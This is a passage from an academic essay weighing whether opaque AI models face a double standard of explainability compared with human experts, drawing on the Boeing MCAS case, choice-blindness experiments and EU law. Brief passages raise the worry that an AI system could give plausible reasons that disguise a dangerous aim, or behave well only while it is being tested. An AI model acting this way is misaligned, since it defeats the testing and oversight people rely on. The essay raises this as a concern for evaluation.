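The Boeing case also shows that a system can be open to inspection without anyone fully understanding it. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX found that the aircraft's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. But during the FAA's review, which took more than 60,000 hours, Boeing and the agency discovered another possible failure, in the flight control computers, that would have required the pilots to react in time. This failure was so unlikely that years of safe flying might never have revealed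 it.

### Does the Boeing case bear on learned models?

Engineers specified when MCAS should act and by how much, whereas the models at the centre of the parity debate learn their behaviour from data. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends intentional explanations for neural networks but makes exceptions that cover MCAS: people should expect deeper explanations of simpler systems, and fixing a malfunction may require intensive knowledge of the system's design. A defender of parity can therefore agree with Günther and Kasirzadeh about the crash without drawing any conclusion about deep networks.

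Conventional methods of showing that an aircraft system is safe assume that its designer can explain every aspect of the design. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* warns that such explanations do not readily extend to systems that learned their task. This weakens the claim that algorithms are easier to examine than brains. Engineers can read every number in a neural network, but the numbers don't reveal a flaw the way MCAS's rules did.

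An intentional explanation sometimes exposes a flaw in a learned model. Zerilli describes a model that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Its "reason" was that snow indicates a wolf, which is plainly a bad reason. Someone repairing the model also needs to know that most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, a fact about how developers built it. But they would hardly know to look for that until they knew the bad reason.

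Part of the lesson from Boeing carries over. Boeing made MCAS use both sensors, limited it to one activation each time the nose rises too high, and prevented it from depriving the pilots of control. These changes would make an aircraft safer whether a written rule or a neural network decided when to push the nose down. So regulators can ask which inputs a model depends on, what happens when one fails and what the model has the power to do, even if nobody knows how it weighs its inputs. This is probably not a double standard, since airlines and hospitals also limit the damage one person can do, for example through co-pilots and second opinions.

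The claim about responsibility carries over less easily. The FAA holds the designer and the maintainer of an AI system accountable, not the system itself, and expects developers to provide assurance that its performance is acceptable. But the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen thinks that opaque AI leaves scientists without rational grounds for trust, partly because nobody can take appropriate responsibility for it. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that people can take responsibility for opaque systems, and that critics overlook how similar human opacity is to that of AI. If Peters is right, developers might meet their responsibility by testing a model thoroughly and limiting its use, and their control over it would not by itself oblige them to explain it.

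### Features that match no human concept

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns models that work properly. They imagine a neural network that accurately recognises pictures of dogs from 1,200 inputs, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, each of which gives the colour of one pixel. The network combines these into more complex features. Some may correspond to something people recognise, such as an edge, but one decisive feature might be:

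x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

If a network uses a feature that matches no human concept, we cannot explain the network by attributing beliefs to it, because we cannot express the feature as a claim such as "dogs have four legs". Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a model a proper black box.

They then consider the explanations that Zerilli and colleagues recommended. The car insurer's list of factors works because the driver understands age and night-time driving, but nobody would understand a list containing the quantity above. Someone could also say that the network would have found a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but that may be true of one picture and false of the next. For Dennett, whose scheme Zerilli and colleagues use, attributing beliefs to a system makes sense only if doing so reliably predicts what it will do, and attributing a "belief" about the second pixel does not.

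Günther and Kasirzadeh object that nobody could check whether a simpler approximation of the network, though it might be easier to describe, captured a feature whose meaning nobody knows. They conclude that only design-level explanations are available for proper black boxes, and that a double standard is unavoidable until better methods exist.

Zerilli argues that an intentional explanation of a model only has to be short and to predict the model's answers, including its answers to new inputs, about as well as people's stated reasons predict theirs. It doesn't have to match what happens inside the model. Zerilli cites research by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid on a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The tool used 137 variables, but an offender's age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict its results. As far as anyone knows, the tool was not a neural network, so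 the example shows only that a complicated calculation can have a simple description. Zerilli also concedes that current methods will probably fail when many features contribute equally, because a short list of features would predict badly and a complete one would be too long to use. How often this happens in models is an empirical question.

Being able to predict a model's output may still not reveal its reasons. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that on one common view, giving someone's reasons means showing why the decision looked good from that person's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions about why the considerations they cite counted in favour of the decision. This presupposes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which a black-box model is not. Graff warns that users may rely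 too much on a model if causal information about it is presented as its reasons.

Human experts also seem to use features that have no names. The radiologists Evans and colleagues tested responded to a signal in the tissue that they could not describe. A colleague could say that a radiologist believed something was wrong, but not which belief about the tissue led her to think so. One can describe the network at that level of detail too, by saying it "believes" there is a dog in the picture. Graff's account adds that the radiologist knows what cancer is and why it matters, and can explain why her suspicion is a reason to call the patient back.

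It is also unclear how a design-level explanation would help with a true black box. The exact formula for a meaningless feature is no easier to evaluate than the answer alone. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, propose asking instead that an algorithm help people understand why its decision is correct. This is easy for a picture of a dog, because anyone can point to the dog, but much harder for a forecast of reoffending, because the outcome that would prove it right hasn't happened yet.

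### Stable, uniform and safe

Hill objects to the parity argument on different grounds. Hill argues that even if AI models are as transparent as human experts, people may still have reason to want AI to be more transparent, because equal transparency concerns how much is hidden, not what the hidden processes might do.

Hill's most dramatic example comes from Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who fear that AI could destroy humanity because a system might find a strange way to fulfil its instructions, such as turning the universe into paper clips. No human would choose that, however little we know about how humans choose. If the system could also give plausible reasons for its decisions, it would be as transparent as a person, but the reasons would help disguise the danger. Hill leaves open whether these fears are justified and argues only that pointing out how opaque people are does not address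 them.

Discrimination is a more ordinary example. Hill thinks the reply that people are biased too works only if machines are biased in the same ways. People will continue to be racist in predictable ways, but models may produce new forms of discrimination and new ways of hiding them.

Muehlhauser's own example of an opaque human process is ducking when someone swings a bat at your eyes. Scientists understand little of how the brain does this, but Hill notes that the process is stable, uniform across people, and safe. Human thinking evolved slowly in similar environments and is relatively fixed, whereas AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data, and have different goals.

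Hill denies that this is prejudice in favour of humans. If new kinds of people evolved as fast as AI and in equally varied environments, and might be just as indifferent to human concerns, nobody should entrust decisions to them either. There might be no relevant difference between people and AI if there were only one kind of AI, it changed as slowly as humans do, and people had observed it long enough to find it as predictable as humans.

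Safety is the most debatable of the three properties. Opaque processes in human minds have contributed to wars and massacres, so Hill can claim only that people are safer than some machines might be. How dangerous a machine is also depends on what it can do. A model that only scores mammograms can miss cancers, but it has no means of causing the kind of catastrophe imagined in the paper-clip thought experiment.

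### Extending a record to new cases

The other two properties, stability and uniformity, matter even for a modest model with an excellent track record. Hill does not explain why, but the reason seems to be how people generalize from observed cases to new ones. Suppose a model makes no serious errors on 3,000 test cases. If those cases are a random sample of the cases it will be used on, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence that it makes such errors less than once in a thousand cases. (A model that made them once in a thousand cases would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through the test without one, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.) The calculation does not cover kinds of cases that the sample left out. To expect the same reliability on those, people need some reason to believe that whatever makes them different will not affect the process that produced the earlier answers.

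People often have reason to expect a human expert to remain accurate in new conditions, because experts have similar bodies and brains, grew up among similar objects, and learned from one another what to look for. If a person had seen wolves only in snowy photographs and had identified every one correctly, nobody would expect a wolf on grass to baffle them, because people know from their own experience that they look at the animal. A model that relied on the snow might have had the same perfect record on those photographs, yet it could fail as soon as the snow was gone.

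One expert's record is also evidence about other experts. Many doctors have examined patients unlike any they met in training, and how they coped is some evidence of how the next doctor will cope. A model's record covers the cases someone tested and cases that share the features the model responds to, but if the model is opaque, nobody knows which features those are. The FAA makes the related point that describing AI in human terms gives the false impression that it will malfunction as a person would.

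If this is right, an expert can deserve more trust than a model with the same record on the same cases, because the expert's record is better evidence of performance on cases outside the test. This is a serious challenge to the parity argument.

### How defenders of parity can reply

The similarity among experts may itself be an untested assumption. Before Evans and colleagues' experiment, most people would probably have assumed that radiologists detect cancer by finding a lump, and would have been surprised that a healthy breast could indicate it. Shared biology is also a better guide to abilities that everyone has, such as ducking or recognising animals, than to expert skills, which come from training that differs between hospitals and countries.

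People's readiness to generalise is also weak evidence. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports that people judge all AIs for the actions of one, although according to Hill, AI systems are too diverse for that. If people overestimate how alike machines are, they may do the same with doctors.

Defenders of parity can also point out that a model's stability can be tested. Developers can freeze a model's settings, run it on the same case many times, and change one detail of the case at a time to see what affects the answer. A radiologist in such an experiment would get tired or remember earlier images. The FAA accordingly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt, and wants different methods for assuring the safety of each. Hill's worry about rapid change applies to learning AI. It applies to a learned model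 only when developers replace it with a new version, and a regulator could require them to repeat the tests on the new version.

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, notes that laypeople trust experts partly because many independently trained experts reach the same conclusion. Ross suggests that developers could likewise build several opaque models with different architectures, train them on different data, and check whether they agree. Agreement between very different models would be stronger evidence than agreement between similar ones, because similar judges are more likely to make the same mistakes, which is a drawback of the uniformity Hill values in people.

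Ross admits that AI lacks the long history that has shown which ways of certifying human experts work, and tentatively proposes measuring a model's history in epochs (complete passes through its training data) instead of years. This seems a poor substitute, because years of practice expose doctors to new diseases and unfamiliar patients, while another epoch takes a model through the same examples again.

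Defenders of parity can also accept the argument about new cases but reject the conclusion that models must be more transparent. If the problem is that a model's record covers too little, hospitals could test it on more kinds of patients and equipment, or use it only for the kinds it has been tested on, as London recommends. If a model passed tests on wolves in forests, fields and zoos, its record would no longer be limited to snow.

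But testers can only include conditions they think of, and an explanation may reveal some they have overlooked. Someone who learns that a model relies on snow knows which photographs to try next. Testing is also less reassuring for the systems that Bostrom and Muehlhauser fear, because a system that disguises its aims might behave well during a test. Zerilli thinks that supervised learning systems, which learn from labelled examples, are too simple to have deceptive motives. That is plausible for a model that classifies scans, so wider testing of such a model may answer most of Hill's concerns. But for systems that make plans and act on them, knowing how the system works could reveal dangers that a test would miss.

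## The case that accountability sets human experts apart

Hill, Günther and Kasirzadeh compare what goes on inside brains and machines. Other critics of the parity argument think the important difference is that human experts are accountable to others. A surgeon who makes a serious mistake may have to explain it to the patient, colleagues and a court, and knows this while operating. On this view, people rightly trust experts partly because of this accountability, so a model with the same track record does not automatically deserve the same trust.

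### The institutions around a judgment

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure raised this objection in 2021, arguing that it is a mistake to compare a single mind with a single neural network because human experts rarely work alone. As Peters (2022) summarises the argument in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, legal norms and social checks can make up for the limits of individual minds, and so make human decisions more transparent and reliable than a model's.

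Other people can catch an expert's bad judgment even when the expert doesn't know what caused it. A trial judge, for example, may not notice that tiredness or dislike has influenced a ruling. But the judge has to write down reasons, the losing side's lawyers will search them for mistakes, and a higher court can overturn the ruling. Similarly, a second radiologist can read the same scan, and journal reviewers can ask for evidence where a researcher has only a hunch.

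Accountability matters even when nobody asks for an explanation. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* points out that clients often follow a solicitor's advice without asking for a detailed account of the reasoning behind it. The solicitor still works under professional rules and must be ready to explain the advice to anyone entitled to ask.

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* notes that Maclure bases the demand for explainable AI on public reason, John Rawls's idea that people who exercise power over citizens should justify it with reasons that citizens of different outlooks can accept. Maclure concludes that an organisation that automates decisions about people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities should have a legal duty to show that it can explain and justify those decisions. The organisation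 might fulfil this duty partly through better procedures instead of a more intelligible model.

The objection corrects a fault in the usual comparison, but it covers fewer judgments than the courtroom example suggests. Nobody reviews most of what a family doctor decides in a day. When a nurse worries about a patient and calls a colleague to the bedside, the colleague examines the patient, not the nurse's reasoning. If institutions justify trust in experts, Maclure's supporters would have to accept that experts whose work nobody checks deserve less trust.

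### What accountability can mean

Critics use "accountability" to mean at least three things: answering for a decision, bearing sanctions for it, and learning from it if it was wrong. Opacity affects each differently.

Being accountable for a decision means giving an account of it to the people entitled to one. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, argue that patients are entitled to one when there are too few livers for everyone who needs a transplant. They agree with London that accuracy helps a hospital get the most benefit from scarce organs. But they think fairness also concerns how the hospital decides, and that patients are owed an explanation because decisions about their health must not be arbitrary. A model cannot answer for its ranking, though the hospital can say what the model was designed to do and how well it has performed. An expert who acts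 on a hunch can give a partial account. She may not know what caused the hunch, but she can say what she examined, why she thought the hunch worth acting on, and what would change her mind.

Sanctions do not depend on explanations in the same way. A negligent doctor can lose money, reputation and the right to practise. A model can lose none of these, but the company that sells it or the hospital that uses it can lose some of them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the injured person has shown that it is likely. *Defending explicability* argues that professionals must understand what they are working with before anyone can hold them responsible for harm, because nobody can have a duty to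 do the impossible. That is a good reason not to blame a doctor for an error she could not detect, but a manufacturer can owe compensation without being to blame.

Critics of the parity argument can say that explanations help people learn from errors, a reason that even those who care only about accuracy might accept. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* observes that, outside AI, people typically use explanations to make sure they change the right part of a decision process. A surgeon who can say which sign she misread lets her colleagues avoid the same mistake, although they will fix the wrong thing if her account is mistaken. AI developers can also correct a model without knowing what caused its errors. They can retrain it on the cases it got wrong, measure whether it now makes fewer errors, and send the correction to every hospital that uses it. With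 an explanation, though, they would not have to guess which new cases to collect.

### Reasons as commitments

Peters thinks Maclure concedes too much. Maclure seems to assume that an individual person, without the support of institutions, is as opaque as an AI system. Peters argues that people can be more transparent than models because of what they do after giving a reason.

If a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for having too little relevant experience and then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. People learn from childhood to expect such criticism, so when they give a reason, they commit themselves to thinking and acting in line with it. Philosophers call this mindshaping. Even if something else caused the first rejection, the recruiter now has a motive to weigh experience in later decisions, and her explanation becomes a better guide to what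 she will do. Peters does not claim that the commitment changes what caused the original decision.

Programs that explain a model's answers have no such effect on the model. One of the best known, LIME, makes small changes to a case, records how the model's answers change, and fits a much simpler model to the results. It then lists the factors that mattered most in the simpler model, such as sneezing and a headache for a diagnosis of flu. If the list is wrong about the original model, that model does not change to match it.

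Peters gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from records in which age and ethnicity are correlated. The model relies on ethnicity, but the explanation program gives age as the reason. Someone who trusts the explanation will often predict the model's answers correctly because of the correlation, but will go wrong in cases where it doesn't hold. These errors will continue until a programmer notices. An official who had given age as the reason would tend to start deciding by age.

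That last step is optimistic. An official who decides by ethnicity but cites age may have found a good cover story, and will have to act on it only if someone compares the decisions. Peters expects the effect to be strongest in fields such as medicine and law, where colleagues check one another, so the argument about commitments depends partly on the institutions that Maclure describes. People seldom accuse one another of inconsistency, which Peters also takes as indirect evidence of self-regulation. But such accusations would be just as rare if nobody was keeping track, and a recruiter's colleagues see few of her rejections.

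The argument also offers little to the rejected applicant, who wants to know why she did not get this job. If the recruiter gave her a false reason, applying it faithfully to later applicants does not make it the reason she was rejected. Future applicants benefit more, because they can find out what the recruiter will look for.

Peters thinks that making a model follow its explanations would usually defeat the purpose, because a model restricted to a simple explanation would lose the accuracy that its complexity made possible. This argument assumes that accuracy requires opacity, which Peters grants to defenders of parity for the sake of argument. It also concerns programs that explain a separate model's outputs after it produces them. Language models that write out reasons before they answer are a different case, and experiments are needed to test whether those reasons guide their answers.

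### Choice blindness

Buckner and others cite choice blindness as evidence that people are opaque. Peters thinks later experiments of the same kind support the other side.

*Choice Blindness* (2011), a summary by the Lund University group behind this research, describes the original 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues. An experimenter showed each participant photographs of two women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. He then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. In some rounds, a card showing the other face was hidden behind each photograph. The experimenter slid over the hidden card while his sleeve covered the chosen photograph, so the participant picked up the face they had rejected.

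*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that in most of these rounds, participants did not notice the switch and were ready to explain why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Their explanations often fitted the face they were holding. Johansson and colleagues compared these explanations with those for real choices and found no substantial differences in how emotional, specific or certain they were. In 2006 they also compared the wording and found very few differences. The Lund group suggests that confabulation, the sincere invention of reasons, may therefore be the norm, and that anyone who thinks people report their reasons truthfully must argue for that view. The similarity is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because a sincere but mistaken explanation can sound the same as a true one.

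Peters accepts the findings but points out that the participants had not given any reasons for their original choice. They failed to notice that what they later said they chose differed from what they had chosen, but the experiment did not test whether they would then make their actions match what they had said.

Peters reports that participants in a follow-up kept choosing the face they had defended, and cites *From change blindness to choice blindness* (2008). That paper's abstract describes a memory test in which participants often remembered the switched choice as their own. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2014) measured later choices directly by having participants choose between the same pairs of faces again. Participants had detected no more than a third of the switches. In the second round they more often chose the faces they had initially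 rejected, and at the end of the experiment they also rated those faces as more attractive when judging each one separately. The switch made participants more likely to choose these faces, which is a weaker effect than Peters's summary suggests.

Peters's other example concerns political opinions. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people on a Swedish university campus to mark on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 statements. One was that the state should take over the running of schools from local councils. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant. The tablet had secretly moved two of these across the midpoint of the scale, so that agreement became disagreement or the reverse. Half the participants only read out their position, and the other half also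 explained it. Everyone could correct any answer that looked wrong, but participants let 143 of the 277 altered answers stand.

Participants rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. This is how often their new answers were on the opposite side of the scale from their original ones:

| What happened to the answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
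| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% |

Giving reasons made the change larger. When measured a few minutes later, participants who had accepted an altered answer had shifted further than those who had corrected it. The difference was about 17 points on a 100-point scale among participants who only read out their position, and about 26 points among those who also had to explain it. Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people.

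This supports the idea that people grow into the reasons they give. But after a week, most of the accepted answers were back on the original side, so the commitment was far from binding. The experiment also tracked opinions about the same statements, while Peters needs evidence that people apply their stated reasons to new cases, as the recruiter does when she reads the next CV.

Results from other experiments are mixed. Strandberg and colleagues report that *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found that switching faces changed preferences in the short term but not a week later. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, when participants missed an alteration to one of their answers, the answer later moved in the direction of the alteration 68 percent of the time. The questionnaire was about what they remembered, so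 the shift may reflect confused memories more than commitment. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* analysed what people said when they failed to detect a switch in decisions about investments and pensions. In that study, 20 percent of the responses implied a significant change of preference, while 62 percent stayed with the initial preference.

Even a strong effect would have drawbacks as well as benefits. The Swedish participants became more consistent with opinions that a tablet had assigned to them. A doctor who invents a respectable reason for a bad hunch may likewise become more predictable without becoming more accurate, and may find the hunch harder to give up.

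### Intuition that began as instruction

Peters also has an argument about experts who cannot give any reasons at all. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick hold that complex operations move from the slow kind to the fast as people gain skill. A medical student learns explicit rules and the grounds for them, applies them under supervision, and eventually applies them without thinking. Years later she may be certain of a diagnosis but have forgotten the reasons. Her judgment is then opaque, but it derives from reasons that her profession examined and approved. A neural network's opaque processing does not, because the network finds its own correlations in the data.

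Peters acknowledges that people absorb stereotypes in the same way and that this can make expert intuition worse. A more basic difficulty is that some expert intuition was never explicit. Evans and colleagues, for example, tested radiologists who responded to a signal that nobody seems to have taught them. Models also often learn from examples that experts have labelled. If radiologists marked the tumours in a model's training images, the model has picked up some of the profession's approved judgment too, although it may use that judgment in unapproved ways. Peters's account may therefore fit a judge's feel for sentencing better than a radiologist's first impression of an image.

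*Defending explicability* also argues that even if an expert can't give her reasons, other people may find them in the norms and habits of her profession. According to the paper, there is no reason why an explanation from the decision-maker should be better than one that others discover. It adds that people who accept only the decision-maker's explanation are applying a double standard of their own unless they can justify this preference.

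Such explanations are often useful. If doctors at one hospital give women less pain relief than men, an investigator may learn more from the hospital's customs than from interviewing each doctor. But norms explain what members of a profession have in common, not why one doctor admitted a patient whom an equally well-trained colleague would have sent home, which is what the patient may want to know. They also don't explain the most opaque part of a hunch. If a nurse calls for help because a rule tells nurses to do so when they are worried, the rule doesn't explain why the nurse was worried.

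Developers can offer explanations of this general kind for models too, by describing what a model is for, who labelled its training data and which errors they trained it to avoid. These descriptions are less informative if the model has learned a correlation its developers did not expect. But a description of a doctor's training is also less informative if she has developed habits her teachers would not recognise.

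### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Defenders of opaque medical AI can also use public reason to reply to Maclure. Citizens are owed acceptable reasons for the use of a tool, and those reasons can concern how well it works. A regulator could say that a model found more cancers than radiologists did in a large trial, raised no more false alarms, and worked equally well for the main groups of patients. Citizens can examine and dispute these claims without knowing how the model works. Requiring an explanation of the mechanism would rule out lithium and other accepted drugs whose mechanisms are not fully understood. An opaque model can meet the standard if public reason requires only good grounds for permitting a tool.

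This reply depends on how well the regulator does its job. It works best for low-risk tools that independent experts have tested before approval and continue to audit. It gives no reason to trust a consumer health app that no authority has examined. It also justifies a policy as a whole, so someone who suffers under a generally good policy may still want to know whether it went wrong in their case.

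According to *Justifiability and AI*, such a person is owed only normative reasons, the ones that count in favour of the decision. The paper's example is a computer-generated waiting list for kidneys. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the next 50 to healthy Black patients in their twenties. Tom, who is Black and in 57th place, asks why he is so far down. A list of factors from a program such as LIME would not help him, because it might not show what produced the ranking and would not show whether the ranking is right. Tom needs someone to defend the ranking by pointing to things such as medical need, the chance that a transplant will succeed and equal treatment, which would be hard to do convincingly in this case.

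The paper compares this with an appeal in the American federal courts. An appeals judge examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not normally ask what actually motivated the decision. The paper also describes a perfectly transparent system for allocating organs that reduces patients' chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Nobody should accept this rule even though everyone could understand it, so understanding a decision is not enough to justify it.

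But courts sometimes examine real motives. The paper acknowledges that a bribe would matter on appeal. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors suspected of excluding jurors because of their race must offer a race-neutral reason, and the trial judge then decides whether that reason is genuine. If officials can invent acceptable reasons for discriminatory decisions, a court that checks only whether the reasons are good will miss the discrimination. The same danger exists when a hospital defends a model's ranking by citing factors the model did not use.

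Tom may also need some facts about causes to find an ordinary mistake. Suppose the waiting list is fair overall but his record contains the wrong blood group. A moral defence of the general ranking would not reveal the error. To find it, he would have to know which information about him the system used and how much that information affected his ranking. This is far less than a full account of the network's processing, so a modest explanation can complement a justification. In a later paper about science, Peters argues that explainable AI can itself provide public reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs, and that some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even when humans do all the reasoning.

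Institutions can check models too. *Justifiability and AI* suggests that people affected by some automated decisions could apply for a justification, much as litigants can appeal. Hospitals can get a second opinion from a doctor or another model, auditors can look for patterns of error, and courts can award damages.

But some checks work less well without reasons. A reviewer can go straight to the weak step in a judge's written argument, but must decide the whole case again if given only a score or a doctor's statement that something looked wrong. Maclure's argument therefore favours decisions that come with reasons, and expert hunches can lack them. It favours humans over machines only to the extent that humans can give reasons that reviewers can use.

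### What the law requires of each side

Judges have the clearest duty to explain themselves. The European Court of Human Rights treats a reasoned judgment as part of the right to a fair trial, although the detail required depends on the case and judges need not address every argument. In the United States, federal judges must state in open court why they chose a particular sentence. Neither duty requires judges to describe the mental process behind the decision.

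Legal systems also tolerate unexplained human judgment in very serious matters. An English jury can convict someone of murder without giving reasons, and jurors commit an offence if they disclose their deliberations. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that juries need not give reasons, provided the accused can understand the verdict from other features of the trial, such as the charges and the questions put to the jury. It ruled against Belgium because the questions had been too vague. Safeguards around a decision can thus partly replace an explanation of it, as Maclure's institutional argument would imply.

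Clinicians have to explain treatments more than they have to explain their own thinking. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. The doctor in that case had not told the claimant, who had diabetes, about a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would become stuck during birth. A patient has a right to information that helps her choose, and doctors can provide it without knowing what first made them suspect a disease.

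In English malpractice law, a doctor is generally not negligent in diagnosis or treatment if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported what she did. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also stand up to logical analysis. The test is whether good reasons for the doctor's conduct exist, and she may rely on reasons that other experts supply. A good track record would not excuse her if no responsible colleague would defend her conduct in the particular case. *Justifiability and AI* proposes a similar standard for models.

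The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further in some respects for automated decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people subject to such automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

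The Court of Justice of the EU explained what this means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment found that the customer might be unable to pay. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. Telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, which resembles what Zerilli and colleagues recommended for their car insurer. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs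 the competing interests.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not, because it applies even when a person makes the final decision on the basis of a system's output. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation that used the system must, on request, clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and no other uses. AI medical devices usually count as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so a patient may have no right to an explanation under Article 86 if a diagnostic model misreads their scan.

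Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, but it depends on their definition of a high-risk system, so people may find it hard to use the right before then.

European law therefore treats people and machines differently, though neither consistently faces the stricter demand. A credit company must describe the principles its system actually applied, while an appeal court will usually accept a judge's stated reasons without asking whether they were the real ones. But the judge's reasons must justify the decision in law, whereas Article 15 requires the company only to explain how it reached the result, not to show that the result was fair. A defender of parity could call the demand for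 actual causes a double standard. Critics can best answer that the public can scrutinize a judge's reasons, which also bind the judge to some extent in later cases, while a rejected customer has little chance of discovering a mistake in a credit score unless the company reveals what went into it.

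## How far experts can explain their own judgments

The parity argument's first premise depends on whether the reasons that judges and other experts give are their real ones. This is an empirical question, which psychologists have studied in students, doctors, radiologists, chess players and people who sort newborn chicks. Experts seem to know quite a lot about some parts of their thinking and almost nothing about others.

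### Plausible reasons and real ones

Much of the case for human opacity goes back to a review article, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, in which Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes by which they judge and choose. In their account, people who are asked why they did something work out what would plausibly make a person act that way, much as a bystander would, instead of looking back at the process. They are right whenever the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

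In one of their studies, which they presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said it had not.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum, and most people missed it until Maier casually set a cord in motion. They then typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that the moving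 cord had helped. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless, and all of them credited that hint for their solution.

People can even reverse cause and effect when explaining their judgments. Students watched one of two versions of an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one and cold in the other. Those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms more irritating, although these were essentially the same in both. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and said that these traits had made them dislike him.

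A study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows helps to explain when people get it right. Participants read a file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They calculated how each detail changed the average rating of the applicant, and compared this with how much participants thought it had influenced them. They also asked people who had not read the file to guess how such details would affect an opinion. In this table of correlations, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match at all:

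| What participants judged | Their reports and the real effects | Their reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants correctly identified what had influenced their opinion of the applicant's intelligence, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. The outsiders presumably guessed well because everyone shares the same ideas about what makes a person seem intelligent. On the other three questions, participants made the same mistakes as the outsiders. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

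These results warrant caution. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. In the job study, each participant read only one version of the file, so the researchers could measure how the spilled coffee affected the average rating but not how it affected any one person's. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own reasons.

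In their critical review *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that researchers need a good test of awareness before concluding that people are unaware of an influence. The test should give consistent results, come soon after the decision, be sensitive enough to detect what people know, and cover the information that really drove the choice. Newell and Shanks think many famous experiments fail to meet at least one of these criteria.

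The stockings are an example. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people may look from left to right and hold off on choosing what they see first. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the previous one and keeps the newer pair if she can't see a difference. She will end up with the pair on the right without considering its position. She is then right to deny that she chose it for its position, and the interviewer has asked her about the wrong cause. She would still be wrong to say that the stockings were better made.

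### What doctors weigh and what they say they weigh

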